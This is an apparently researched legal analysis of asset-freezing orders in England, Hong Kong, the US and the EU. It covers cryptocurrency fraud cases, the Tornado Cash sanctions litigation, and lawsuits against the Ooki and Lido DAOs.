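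Because the defendant is absent, the claimant owes the judge full and frank disclosure. This means telling the judge about facts and legal arguments that favour the defendant, including possible defences. A judge who later learns that the claimant held something back can discharge the order but does not have to. *Jurisdictional Gateways and Freezing Orders* (Tonnard, 2026) describes *Gilbert v Broadoak*, a 2026 case in which the judge found significant breaches of the duty but declined to discharge the freeze on that ground alone.

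The claimant must also give an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to the court to compensate the defendant if the order causes loss and the court thinks the claimant should pay. Judges can extend the promise to cover other people's losses and can require a bank guarantee to back it. Public bodies enforcing the law usually avoid this financial risk because they do not have to give the undertaking.

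Lawyers must base the order on the Ministry of Justice's *Model Order for a Freezing Injunction* (2025) and tell the judge about any changes they have made to the model. The order opens with a penal notice, a warning that anyone who disobeys may go to prison, pay a fine or lose assets. The freeze normally covers assets up to the value of the claim, plus an allowance for interest and costs. Defendants may still spend a fixed weekly sum on living expenses, pay their lawyers and carry on ordinary business. They must tell the claimant's lawyers what they own and then confirm it on oath, which can reveal accounts the claimant didn't know about. A defendant can end the freeze by paying the full sum into court.

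A without-notice order must also set a return date, usually seven or 14 days later, when the defendant can come to court and oppose the order. The judge then either discharges it or continues it, normally until trial.

### How strong the claim must be

For several years judges disagreed about what a "good arguable case" meant. The Court of Appeal settled the question in September 2024 in a dispute between Unitel, an Angolan telephone company, and its founder, Isabel dos Santos. Unitel had lent about €323 million and $43 million to a Dutch company that she owned. When the interest payments stopped, Unitel sued the Dutch company and later asked the English court to freeze dos Santos's own assets.

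Dos Santos's lawyers argued that a claimant must have the better of the argument, the test English courts use to decide whether they have jurisdiction over a claim against someone abroad. Flaux (2024), in *Isabel dos Santos v Unitel S.A*, rejected this and kept the looser test, which a claim can meet even if it will probably fail. The three judges also agreed that this test is the same as a "serious issue to be tried", the test for other temporary injunctions, although judges in 2026 were still using the older phrase.

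The main argument for a stricter test is that a freeze does great damage to someone who may owe nothing. Most Canadian provinces require a strong prima facie case for this reason, and Flaux was at first inclined to make the English test slightly stricter too, but Lord Justice Popplewell changed his mind. Popplewell accepted that freezes can be harsh, but thought that judges should protect defendants by closely examining the risk of dissipation, allowing exceptions for necessary spending and enforcing the undertaking in damages. This approach relies heavily on evidence that money is about to disappear, and that evidence proved false in the DEBT Box and My Forex Funds cases.

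Unitel's application was also very slow for a freeze. The company gave notice in October 2022 but did not obtain the order until December 2023, partly because the lawyers had agreed to deal with other questions first. Courts in other countries had already frozen assets belonging to dos Santos, so Unitel had less to gain from surprise.

### Why a bank obeys an order addressed to its customer

A freezing injunction is an order in personam. It gives the claimant no security over the money, as Stevens & Bolton's *The freezing injunction at 50* notes, so if the defendant goes bankrupt, the claimant has to share with the other creditors. If the order bound only the defendant, it would also be of little use against a fraudster willing to risk prison.

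But anyone who knowingly helps the defendant break the order, or knowingly permits a breach, is also in contempt of court. The claimant's lawyers therefore often send the order to the bank before they tell the defendant. Once the bank has notice, it risks punishment if it releases the money, so the freeze depends much less on the defendant's willingness to obey.

The model order also protects the bank. The bank can still use the customer's deposits to repay earlier loans, and it need not check how the customer spends a withdrawal that appears to be permitted. The claimant pays the bank's reasonable costs of searching for accounts and bears the loss if the bank is merely careless. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Barclays did not have to compensate the customs authorities for failing to stop payments out of accounts covered by two freezing orders it had received.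 Contempt requires knowledge, and the bank owed the claimant no separate duty of care.

The threat is much weaker outside England, even when the order is worldwide. A worldwide order requires defendants to leave their assets alone wherever those assets are, but it binds a foreign bank in only two situations. In the first, the bank is subject to the English court's jurisdiction, has received written notice at an address in England or Wales and is able to prevent the breach. In the second, a court in the bank's own country has enforced the order. Even in the first situation, the bank may follow what it reasonably believes to be its obligations under the law of the place where the money is.

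Claimants can also have trouble following money to a named person abroad. In *Gilbert*, the claimants had won a judgment of about £4.2 million against a finance company and found that large sums had gone to, or been spent for, a woman in Spain and a Spanish company. A judge froze the assets of both without notice. Tonnard explains that the court discharged the order at a later hearing because, once the main case was over, none of the rules that let a claimant bring someone from abroad before an English court applied. The Court of Appeal was due to consider one of those rules in late July 2026.

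### Claiming the asset itself

A victim of theft may have a stronger claim than an ordinary creditor, because the stolen asset may still belong to the victim. The victim can then ask for a proprietary injunction, which stops anyone bound by it from dealing with that asset or with whatever the thief exchanged it for. Victims of fraud often ask for both a proprietary injunction and a freezing injunction.

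| | Freezing injunction | Proprietary injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Assets covered | Any assets of the defendant, usually up to the value of the claim | The disputed asset or its traceable proceeds |
| Risk of dissipation | The claimant must prove a real risk | Not a separate requirement |
| Living costs and lawyers | The defendant can normally pay them | Normally not from the disputed asset if the defendant has other money |
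| If the defendant goes bankrupt | The claimant shares with other creditors | The claimant can keep the asset out of the bankruptcy if the claim succeeds |

A proprietary injunction can be fairer than a Mareva order because it leaves the defendant's other property alone. DCC's *Cryptocurrency Dispute* reports that a Hong Kong court granted a proprietary injunction in a dispute over 999 bitcoin but refused a Mareva order. The court also limited the injunction to bitcoin still in the defendant's possession or control, to avoid oppressing the defendant.

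But the claimant must connect the asset to the theft, much as the American government must in a civil forfeiture case. The claim may also fail against someone who bought the asset in good faith and without notice of the theft.

### The American refusal and the European deadline

The US Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999) that federal judges have no general power to make a Mareva order. Investors held about $75 million of unsecured notes from a Mexican toll-road builder in serious financial trouble. The company was using its remaining assets to pay other creditors, including its workers and the Mexican government, and a trial judge ordered it to stop.

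The Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that federal judges have only the powers that the English Court of Chancery had in 1789, and that English judges did not freeze assets for ordinary creditors until 1975. In his view, a creditor with no judgment and no claim to a particular asset had no right to interfere with how a debtor used its property, and only Congress could change that. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the dissenters that courts of equity had always adapted to new conditions, and that debtors could now move money abroad much faster than in 1789.

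A federal judge can still freeze assets where the claimant says a particular fund belongs to them, or seeks an equitable remedy such as the defendant's profits from wrongdoing. Congress has also authorised the freezes that the SEC, the CFTC and the FTC obtain. Federal judges can also use the attachment laws of the state where they sit, which let a creditor tie up property before judgment under conditions set by that state. A fraud victim who can trace stolen money therefore has a fair chance of freezing it, while a supplier with an unpaid invoice usually has to rely on attachment.

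The European Union has instead created a freezing order for ordinary creditors, but it covers only bank accounts in cross-border cases. Since January 2017, courts in every member state except Denmark have been able to issue a European Account Preservation Order without warning the debtor. A creditor who has not yet won a judgment must show that the order is urgently needed and that the claim is likely to succeed, which is more than an English judge requires.

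The EU regulation also requires the court to decide within ten working days of a complete application, or within five if the creditor already has a judgment. The bank must freeze the money without delay and normally report what it has frozen by the end of the third working day afterwards. A creditor who has not yet sued must do so within 30 days of applying or 14 days of the order, whichever is later. Two weeks is a long time for a court to consider an urgent freeze, but its order then takes effect in other participating countries without a further hearing. The creditor must name the debtor, and the order does not cover cryptocurrency.

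### Defendants known only by description

In 2017 Judge David Waksman granted the first English worldwide freezing order against "persons unknown", defendants whom nobody could identify. Earlier that year, hackers had broken into the email of a company called CMOC and sent its bank false payment instructions, and the money went to accounts in many countries. Waksman saw that the order would be useful even if none of the hackers ever read it, because CMOC could send it to the banks and demand the names of the account holders. The court later allowed CMOC to serve some defendants through Facebook and WhatsApp.

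A description can replace a defendant's name only if it picks out the right people. In *Gary Jones v Persons Unknown* (2022), a case about a fraudulent trading platform, the description identified the defendants by what they had done. Davis Polk's commentary *Hong Kong court discharges proprietary injunction against cryptocurrency* reports a Hong Kong court's warning that a claimant may not include companies whose identity is already known among the "persons unknown". According to the law firm Reed Smith, an English judge in the *Fetch.AI* case of 2021 thought a proposed freeze too wide because it would have caught people who had no reason to know they had received stolen tokens.

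In 2019, the UK Supreme Court limited claims against unnamed defendants in *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance*. A hit-and-run driver had injured Bianca Cameron, and she wanted to sue the driver without knowing who it was. Lord Sumption distinguished between anonymous people whom a claimant can locate, such as squatters in a building, and people whom nobody can identify or find. He held that a court could not proceed against the driver, because nobody could tell the driver about the case and the driver would therefore have no chance to be heard.

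A cryptocurrency thief falls between the squatter and the driver. The thief's name may be unknown, but anyone can send a message to the wallet holding the proceeds. The main question under *Cameron* is therefore whether that message is likely to reach whoever controls the wallet.

In 2023 the Supreme Court went further in *Wolverhampton City Council v London Gypsies and Travellers*. Local councils wanted injunctions against people who might camp on their land in future but had not yet done anything wrong. The court held that judges can bind such newcomers if there is a compelling need, the order is limited in time and place, and the council takes proper steps to publicise it and allow objections. The case was about land, not money, but it confirmed that an injunction can bind people whom nobody could have named when the judge made it.

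Singapore's High Court adopted the English approach in *CLM v CLN* (2022). An American businessman said thieves had stolen about $7 million in bitcoin and ether from him. The court granted a proprietary injunction and a worldwide freeze against the unknown thieves, and ordered two exchanges to provide information. It held that cryptocurrency was property that a court could protect in this way.

In the same year, Justice Andrea Masley of New York let lawyers for LCX, an exchange in Liechtenstein, deliver court papers in a new way, by sending a wallet a token containing a link to the documents. Thieves had taken almost $8 million from LCX, and investigators had traced about $1.3 million of it to that wallet. An English court permitted similar service weeks later. Han Kun (2026) describes a Hong Kong decision that sets a precedent for injunctions in token form.

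A token proves that the papers reached the wallet, and anyone who later looks at the wallet's public transaction record can see that an order exists. But the token does not prove that the holder opened the link, and it cannot stop the holder from sending the money on. If only a program controls the wallet, there is still no defendant.

### Online sellers known only by their shop names

American brand owners use freezes against unidentified defendants on a far larger scale. A company that believes online shops are selling counterfeits sues dozens or hundreds of them in one case, mainly in the federal court in Chicago. It lists the shops in an attachment called Schedule A, often identified only by their names on Amazon, eBay or a similar marketplace. It asks the judge to keep the list secret at first. The judge hears only the brand's lawyers and issues a temporary restraining order. The marketplace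 or payment company then freezes the sellers' accounts, and many sellers learn of the lawsuit only when they can no longer withdraw their money.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, estimated in 2023 that plaintiffs had filed more than 3,000 such cases against several hundred thousand sellers. A plaintiff pays one filing fee of about $400 however many sellers it sues, so the fee for suing 200 together is about $2 per seller.

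Supporters of these orders argue that counterfeiters are often abroad, use false names and can empty an account and open a new shop within hours of a warning. They also argue that suing them one at a time would cost more than it recovered. In 2020 Judge Thomas Durkin accepted a version of this argument from Bose, the audio company. He reasoned that Bose could sue the sellers in one case because it faced a swarm of them and the harm came from their combined attack.

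In the same court and the same year, Judge Edmond Chang took the opposite view in a case the cosmetics company Estée Lauder brought against 79 sellers. He did not think that selling similar counterfeits was enough to connect the sellers. Joining unrelated sellers in one case also makes mistakes harder to find, because a judge who holds one hearing for all of them is unlikely to examine the evidence against each.

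Other judges object to the freezes themselves. Under *Grupo Mexicano*, a brand owner cannot freeze money just to ensure that a seller can pay damages, so its lawyers say they want the seller's profits, which is an equitable remedy. Judge Steven Seeger noted in 2023 that plaintiffs who obtained a freeze on this basis usually went on to ask for statutory damages instead. In August 2025 Judge John Kness, who had granted such orders before, refused one to the vehicle maker Eicher Motors and criticised the routine use of secrecy and asset freezes in Schedule A cases.

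The objections have force because the amount frozen may bear no relation to the alleged wrong. A shop that has sold one suspect item for $20 can lose access to the proceeds of all its other sales. As in small forfeiture cases, an innocent owner may find it cheaper to give in than to hire a lawyer.

These freezes work without anyone finding out who owns the shop, because the marketplace can identify each account and has a US business that a judge can punish. Private claimants who trace stolen cryptocurrency to an offshore exchange do not have that advantage.

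### Wilden: fifty days from discovery to freeze

Stephen Wilden, the managing director of a German engineering company, lost his life savings to a caller who used the name Brian Smith. Vassall-Adams (2026), in *Wilden v Person Unknown*, set out the fraud in detail because he thought there might be other victims. Smith rang Wilden on 1 December 2025 and offered to recover bitcoin that Wilden had lost when a trading platform closed in about 2021. Smith was convincing because he knew the dates and balances of Wilden's old account.

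Smith set up a new wallet for Wilden through screen-sharing software. He then persuaded Wilden to send more bitcoin to it, supposedly to meet technical and regulatory requirements. Wilden bought bitcoin on four well-known exchanges and sent about 32.46 of them, worth nearly €2.6 million, in 49 transactions to wallets that belonged to the fraudsters. On 26 January 2026 Wilden's password stopped working and Smith stopped answering.

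| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Wilden finds himself locked out and realises that he has been defrauded | 0 |
| 15 March | Investigators finish their tracing report | 48 |
| 17 March | Mrs Justice Obi grants a worldwide freeze and a disclosure order without notice | 50 |
| 14 May | Return hearing | 108 |
| 5 June | Vassall-Adams continues the freeze until trial | 130 |

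Detecting the fraud and gathering evidence took up nearly all of the 50-day delay. The judge, Obi, made her order two days after the tracing report, so an instant decision would have saved at most two days. Wilden had already sent everything by the day he discovered the fraud. The return hearing came 58 days after the order, although a week or two is usual, and Wilden had still not issued a claim form by then.

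The investigators traced all the bitcoin to HTX, an exchange formerly called Huobi. The fraudsters had mixed it with other people's coins on the way, so the investigators calculated Wilden's share of the roughly 33.04 bitcoin that reached HTX. They expected HTX to hold identity documents for whoever controlled the receiving account. Wilden's lawyers asked the exchange to freeze the bitcoin and preserve its records, but it sent stock replies advising him to tell the police. Huobi Global, the Panamanian company believed to own HTX, gave much the same answer to the court's disclosure order and did not comply.

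Vassall-Adams found the legal tests easily met. He found a good arguable case of deceit and inferred a very high risk of dissipation from the mixing of the coins and HTX's unwillingness to help. He accepted Wilden's undertaking in damages even though Wilden probably could not have paid much, because the fraud itself had taken his money. He also ordered Smith and Huobi to pay Wilden's costs of £60,993.91.

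It is much less clear that the order froze anything. Smith had no obvious reason to obey it, and nothing in the judgment shows that HTX had blocked the account. If the order used the standard wording on people abroad, HTX's owner would risk contempt for releasing the bitcoin only in the same limited circumstances as a foreign bank. The disclosure order did bind Huobi directly, but an English court would struggle to enforce it against a company that hides where it is and who runs it. Britain's financial regulator was already suing HTX and had also complained that its ownership was hidden.

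An earlier case, *Gary Jones v Persons Unknown*, also suggests caution. Investigators found a wallet connected with the Huobi exchange that held about 489 bitcoin on 1 April 2022, but a later report showed that the balance had fallen despite a proprietary freezing order.

Wilden's order could still be useful if the bitcoin moves to an exchange that obeys English courts, because his lawyers could send the order there at once. It is less clear than the judgment suggests that his case belonged in an English court. Vassall-Adams thought that Smith appeared to be in England, but the evidence was mainly British telephone numbers and an accent that sounded British to a German speaker, and nobody was there to dispute it.

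### Smithers: freezing before the tracing is certain

In *Smithers v Persons Unknown*, the claimants moved faster, and the court had to decide how much inaccuracy to tolerate in exchange for that speed. Cadbury, in *Served on the blockchain*, reports that two people lost the equivalent of about £10.5 million to a fake trading platform, with the last transfer made on 10 October 2025. Tonnard dates the first freezing order to 31 October, three weeks later.

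By the return hearing in January 2026, the claimants' tracing method had been questioned. It assumed that the last coins to enter a wallet were the first to leave. RPC's *Cryptocurrency* explains that the court compared this with a method that follows each separate unit of bitcoin recorded on the blockchain. The assumption can point to the wrong wallet if the coins that left were really someone else's. The court continued the order despite the risk that it had frozen innocent people's money.

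The judge also found a real risk of dissipation because cryptocurrency is easy to move and hard to recover, according to DLA Piper's *Freezing Cryptoassets* (2026). This reasoning is realistic about thieves, but it would apply to almost any holder of cryptocurrency, so it does little to protect an innocent person whose wallet the investigators have mistakenly linked to a fraud. Popplewell had relied on careful scrutiny of the risk of dissipation when he defended a low test for the strength of the claim.

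Lawyers' accounts of the case conflict. Enyo Law's *Recent guidance from the High Court on establishing jurisdiction in crypto-fraud claims* (2026) dates the first order to mid-February 2026 and describes software that drained victims' wallets, not a false trading platform. Enyo Law, DLA Piper and Tonnard all report a ruling that when someone takes cryptocurrency from a person who lives in England, there is a good arguable case that the damage occurs in England, which gives English courts jurisdiction. But Cadbury says the claimants live in Canada and Switzerland. If Cadbury is right, it is hard to see how the principle helped these two claimants, though it will help English victims.

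The claimants got further than Wilden. In March 2026 they served the holders of the receiving wallets by sending them tokens or short messages in bitcoin transactions, with links to the court papers, but they could not serve three of the addresses. Three people who had been served came forward to explain themselves, and the claimants did not seek judgment against them at that stage. Mr Justice Bright then gave judgment against other recipients who had not answered.

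Bright ordered the return of the bitcoin because each unit remains identifiable until someone spends it, so these were the same coins the fraudsters had taken. He treated ether and the dollar token USD Coin more like cash and awarded compensation for them. But an order to return bitcoin from a self-custody wallet works only if someone with the key is willing to obey or within reach of punishment.

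### A Hong Kong freeze that the judge should not have granted

Freezing an exchange's pooled wallet creates a different risk for innocent people. Customers send cryptocurrency to deposit addresses the exchange has assigned them. The exchange regularly moves those deposits into the pooled wallet and records each customer's balance, including the suspect's, only in its own accounts. A freeze would therefore stop the exchange from using the wallet to pay other customers' withdrawals.

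Wang Weiqing, who said thieves had taken his cryptocurrency, traced almost $6 million in Tether's dollar tokens to a wallet of this kind at Binance. In November 2022, Binance told his lawyers that it could not freeze the wallet, which was shared. It did offer a seven-day hold on the individual accounts he had identified, so that he could get a court order or the police could make a request.

On 25 November Wang obtained, without notice, a worldwide Mareva injunction and a proprietary injunction that covered the shared wallet from a Hong Kong judge. He did not show the judge the letters from Binance. He also did not properly explain what kind of wallet it was, or that Binance might have a defence as a good-faith purchaser of the tokens. He later agreed to give up the Mareva order against the wallet.

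The court set aside the proprietary injunction on 17 October 2025, nearly three years after granting it. According to Reed Smith, the court found that the failure to disclose was not innocent, and that Wang had no good reason to apply in secret when he had already been writing to Binance about a freeze. He had also given no evidence that he could honour his undertaking in damages. The court still ordered Binance's operator to use its best endeavours to provide information about the accounts that had received the tokens.

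The Hong Kong judge followed an English case from 2023, *Piroozzadeh v Persons Unknown*, in which Mr Justice Trower had discharged a similar injunction against Binance. Mondaq's *High Court sets aside interim proprietary injunction against cryptocurrency exchange Binance* reports Binance's argument that it could not have complied, because the tokens had gone into its shared wallet and left in the ordinary course of business before it received the order. According to RPC's *Binance successfully challenges interim proprietary injunction over deposited cryptoassets*, the claimant had told the first judge about this pooling but not that it might give Binance a defence.

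Trower suggested that a claimant who fears a tip-off can get an order against the fraudsters alone and send it to the exchange. An exchange within the court's reach would then have the same reason as a bank to stop the suspect's withdrawals, and its other customers could keep using their accounts.

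## Listing and suing software and leaderless organisations

The English and Hong Kong courts that dealt with stolen cryptocurrency directed their orders at named and unnamed people and at the exchanges holding the coins. The US Treasury can also put a wallet's address on its sanctions list. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) first did this on 28 November 2018, when it listed Ali Khorashadizadeh and Mohammad Ghorbaniyan, two men in Iran. OFAC accused them of changing bitcoin into Iranian rials for the hackers behind SamSam, a program that locked the files of hospitals, universities, government agencies and other victims until they paid a ransom. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *OFAC Lists Digital Currency Addresses First Time Releases New Guidance* (2018), the men had used the listed addresses to process more than 7,000 transactions with over 40 exchanges.

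### What listing an address does

Each listing still targeted a man rather than his wallet. The Federal Register notice (2018) includes Khorashadizadeh's bitcoin address with his email addresses and passport number as identifying information. The block covered everything he owned within US jurisdiction, including bitcoin at addresses OFAC had never found.

An exchange can use a listed address much as a bank uses a listed name. If the exchange holds bitcoin for the person behind the address, it must block the bitcoin. WilmerHale's *OFAC Identifies Digital Currency Addresses in Sanctions Designations* (2018) notes that OFAC published guidance the same day on how to do so. The law firm Akin Gump warned in *OFAC Adds Iranian Bitcoin Exchangers Names and Wallet Addresses* that ordinary users might also have to check whether anyone they traded with was linked to the published addresses.

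Listing an address only makes its coins harder to spend at firms that obey American law. It changes nothing on the blockchain, so the holder can still send the coins to anyone willing to take them and can create a new address in seconds.

### Fitting Tornado Cash into the definitions

OFAC listed the two Iranians under Executive Order 13694, which President Barack Obama signed in 2015 to punish serious cyberattacks. The order lets the Treasury block the property of any person who takes part in such attacks or materially supports them. It defines a person as an individual or entity, and an entity as a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup or other organisation. A group needs no charter or registration to qualify. But the definition does not mention software, so OFAC had to identify an organisation before it could sanction Tornado Cash.

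Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. Its central smart contracts are pools, each of which accepts deposits of one fixed size. Someone who deposits 100 ether in a pool receives a secret code, and anyone with that code can later withdraw 100 ether to a different address. An observer can easily match the deposit to the withdrawal if only one person is using the pool, but not if thousands are, because all the deposits and withdrawals are the same size.

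The developers, including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, put the software on Ethereum in 2019 and could at first change the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to alter or remove the pools. People could still change other parts of the system, such as the register of relayers, which are third parties who pay a user's network fee so that the payment does not identify the user. Relayers usually paid a charge, which the software shared among people who had locked up a token called TORN to vote. These voters formed a DAO that could change some optional features.

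On 8 August 2022 OFAC listed the website of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, along with 37 smart contracts and a donation address. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation already under sanctions (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). Three months later OFAC replaced this listing with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses.

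The designation treated Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO, and the smart contracts as that entity's property, so Americans could no longer use the pools without a licence. Six users sued. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and another had started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency to his home address. In their *Tornado Cash Summary Judgment Reply* (2023), they argued that the Treasury had failed to show a foreign national, property or an interest in property, all of which IEEPA requires.

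Judge Robert Pitman, in Texas, ruled for the Treasury on 17 August 2023. Money Laundering News' *Complex Civil and Criminal Cases Converge* (2023) explains that he found Tornado Cash to be an association in the ordinary sense, and so a person whom OFAC could list. He gave what the appeal judges later called "heightened deference" to the Treasury's own definition of property, which includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever". He thought the pools were a simple kind of contract, in which one side makes a standing offer and the other accepts by acting on it. A vending machine works the same way. He also found that the DAO had an interest in the smart contracts because it profited from the mixing.

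### Van Loon: property must have a possible owner

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed this decision on 26 November 2024. Between the two rulings, the Supreme Court had decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, which required judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) wrote for three judges and began with the word "property", which IEEPA does not define.

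Dictionaries from around 1977, when Congress passed the Act, describe property as something a person can own. Ownership normally includes some control over the thing and the right to exclude others from it. Nobody can control the pools or exclude anyone from them. The developers cannot change them, and the DAO cannot vote to close them. Willett observed that even the North Korean hackers could still retrieve their money while the sanctions were in force.

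That was enough to decide the case, but Willett also applied the Treasury's own definition, which lists dozens of examples, from bank deposits and ships to patents. Since all of them are things people can own, he read the general words at the end, "any other property", as covering only things people can own. The Treasury compared the code to a patent because the code produced income. Willett answered that patents have owners, and that the fees came from the relayer register, which people could still change, not from the pools.

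The pools were not contracts either, because a contract needs at least two parties and here there was only a user and code. The owner of a vending machine can refill it, move it or unplug it, whereas nobody can shut down the pools. Willett added that if the developers had ever made an offer to users, they withdrew it when they gave up control. This is doubtful, because someone who switches on a vending machine and throws away the key has lost the power to withdraw the offer but has not withdrawn it. His main objection, that nobody was there to agree to anything, does not depend on this point.

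Finally, the Treasury argued that the pools were "services of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that services involve human effort, and that the pools were tools for providing a service.

| Issue | Pitman (2023) | Fifth Circuit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Is Tornado Cash an entity that OFAC can list? | Yes, an association | Not decided |
| Are the unchangeable pools property? | Yes | No, because nobody can own them |
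| Are they contracts? | Yes, like a vending machine's standing offer | No, because there is no second party |
| Does Tornado Cash have an interest in them? | Yes, through the DAO's profits | Not decided |

The two courts disagreed mainly about what a sanctions law is for, and less about how the software works. Pitman read the law as letting OFAC deter Americans from adding their money to a pool that hides stolen funds, even though OFAC could not close the pool. Deterrence would have had some practical value, because a mixer conceals less when fewer people use it. Willett read the law as giving the President power over things that foreigners own. He accepted that this left a gap in the law, but held that only Congress can extend the power to things that nobody owns.

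The ruling concerned the software code, not the ether in the pools. A withdrawal code held by a hacker on the sanctions list is still something of value, and Americans still may not help the hacker use it. But the pool has no custodian who could refuse the withdrawal.

The Fifth Circuit left open the possibility that OFAC could list some smart contracts. Willett wrote that someone could own a contract that its developers can still replace or disconnect, and BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* (2024) points out that many DAOs keep this kind of control. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to give up control permanently, although they then can't repair mistakes in the code. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that instead requires DAOs to use contracts they can amend, and a DAO that complies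 may bring itself under OFAC's authority.

In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told Pitman's court that OFAC had removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, more than two and a half years after the first designation. In April Pitman still declared the designation unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it. A similar challenge before the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, could have produced a conflicting decision. The court ended that case in July 2025 at both sides' request, without deciding whether unchangeable code is property.

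### Ooki DAO: serving papers through a chat box

While the Tornado Cash case was beginning, the CFTC sued Ooki DAO, whose members could still control its software. The software was a trading program on Ethereum that let anyone with a wallet bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX had run it since 2019 and held administrator keys, which let the company change the code, pause trading and direct the money inside the smart contracts. In August 2021 the company's founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred the keys to the DAO, which was later renamed Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that they expected the transfer to put the business beyond the reach of regulators.

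The agency filed its case on 22 September 2022, alleging that the DAO was running an unregistered exchange without checking its customers' identities. To start a lawsuit, a claimant must serve the defendant, which means delivering the court papers in a way the law recognises. Ooki DAO had no office, postal address or officers, so the CFTC put the papers in the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in its discussion forum.

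Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, objected. Some argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He wrote that the CFTC was suing the token holders as a group because they had taken over the keys and voted on how to use them. If the agency could have sued the company for controlling the program, it could sue the group that had replaced the company.

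California law lets a claimant sue an unincorporated association under its common name. The association must have at least two members who joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, and fairness must require the court to recognise it. Orrick found that the token holders had consented because they could have sold their tokens. He found that their purpose, governing the DAO, was lawful because a trading platform can operate legally if it follows the rules. He distinguished earlier cases in which Californian courts had refused to treat street gangs as associations. He also found that fairness favoured the CFTC, because "someone must be responsible" when the program was allegedly breaking federal law.

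This reasoning is weakest for people who held tokens but never voted. Orrick counted them as members because he saw no other reason in the case file for holding a token, though an obvious possible reason is that they hoped its price would rise. But he was deciding only whether the CFTC could sue and serve the DAO, and did not make any individual pay.

Orrick's reasons for accepting service were stronger. Token holders discussed proposals on the forum before voting, so a message there was likely to reach at least some of them. They had in fact debated the lawsuit and held an informal vote on how to respond. At a hearing on 7 December the CFTC mentioned that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, and Orrick ordered the agency to serve them too. He treated service as complete on 20 December, 89 days after the agency filed the case. The delay need not have held up a freeze, which a court can issue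 before service, but it shows how long a contested search for a defendant can take.

### What the default judgment could reach

Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO. The objectors had warned that this would happen, and argued that the CFTC had designed the case to win without a contest over whether a DAO can break the law. Orrick thought the DAO had made a strategic choice not to appear, since its members plainly knew about the case. Anyone who came forward to defend it would also have risked being held responsible by the CFTC. His *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* of 8 June 2023 took the agency's factual allegations as true and ruled that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, whose definition of the term expressly includes associations. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that an uncontested judgment has limited value as a precedent.

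The court's *Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, permanently banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and ordered it to take down its website. Because the DAO had ignored the lawsuit and might ignore the judgment too, Orrick extended the order to every US web host and domain registrar that received notice of it, requiring them to remove the pages within their control and preserve the records. English freezing injunctions bind banks that receive notice of them in much the same way.

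The order worked less well against the program and the money. According to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*, it did not require anyone to shut down the software on the blockchain, so a user who could reach the smart contracts without the website could presumably continue using them. The judgment named no bank or exchange from which the CFTC could collect the penalty. The DAO kept its fees in a shared treasury, and Orrick noted that nobody had alleged that individual token holders could control those funds. A judge could not have moved or frozen the treasury by threatening one holder with prison. That would have taken enough votes, or the cooperation of someone who could disable the tokens in it.

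### Lido DAO: the investors as partners

A private lawsuit against Lido DAO tested whether a DAO's members could be personally liable for its debts. Ethereum rewards people who lock up ether as collateral and check transactions, which is called staking. Lido pools ether from users who do not want to stake alone. According to the complaint, it had more than $30 billion staked at one time, kept 5% of the rewards and had over 70 employees. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its voting tokens in spring 2023, sold them at a loss in June and sued in December. He argued that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities.

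In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Lido did not respond to the lawsuit. After the court allowed Samuels to serve it by alternative means, a company called Dolphin CL appeared and argued that Lido was only autonomous software. Judge Chhabria (2024) rejected this because the complaint described a business that hired staff, kept a treasury and made decisions by vote. He remarked that Lido's large investors, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, "do not have the audacity" to make the same argument.

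The investors argued instead that Lido was not a general partnership. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they don't intend to. Each general partner is normally liable for all the partnership's debts. The investors objected that partners must normally agree to admit a new member, but anyone could buy Lido's tokens. Chhabria replied that partners can change this rule by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that the founders appeared to have done so when they designed the DAO.

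He then considered how much each investor had allegedly done. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and had reportedly guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced plans to take part in governance. Dragonfly had spent $25 million and used its votes to approve the sale of more tokens to itself. He kept all three in the case but dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures, because the plaintiff alleged little more than that the firm had bought tokens and praised the project.

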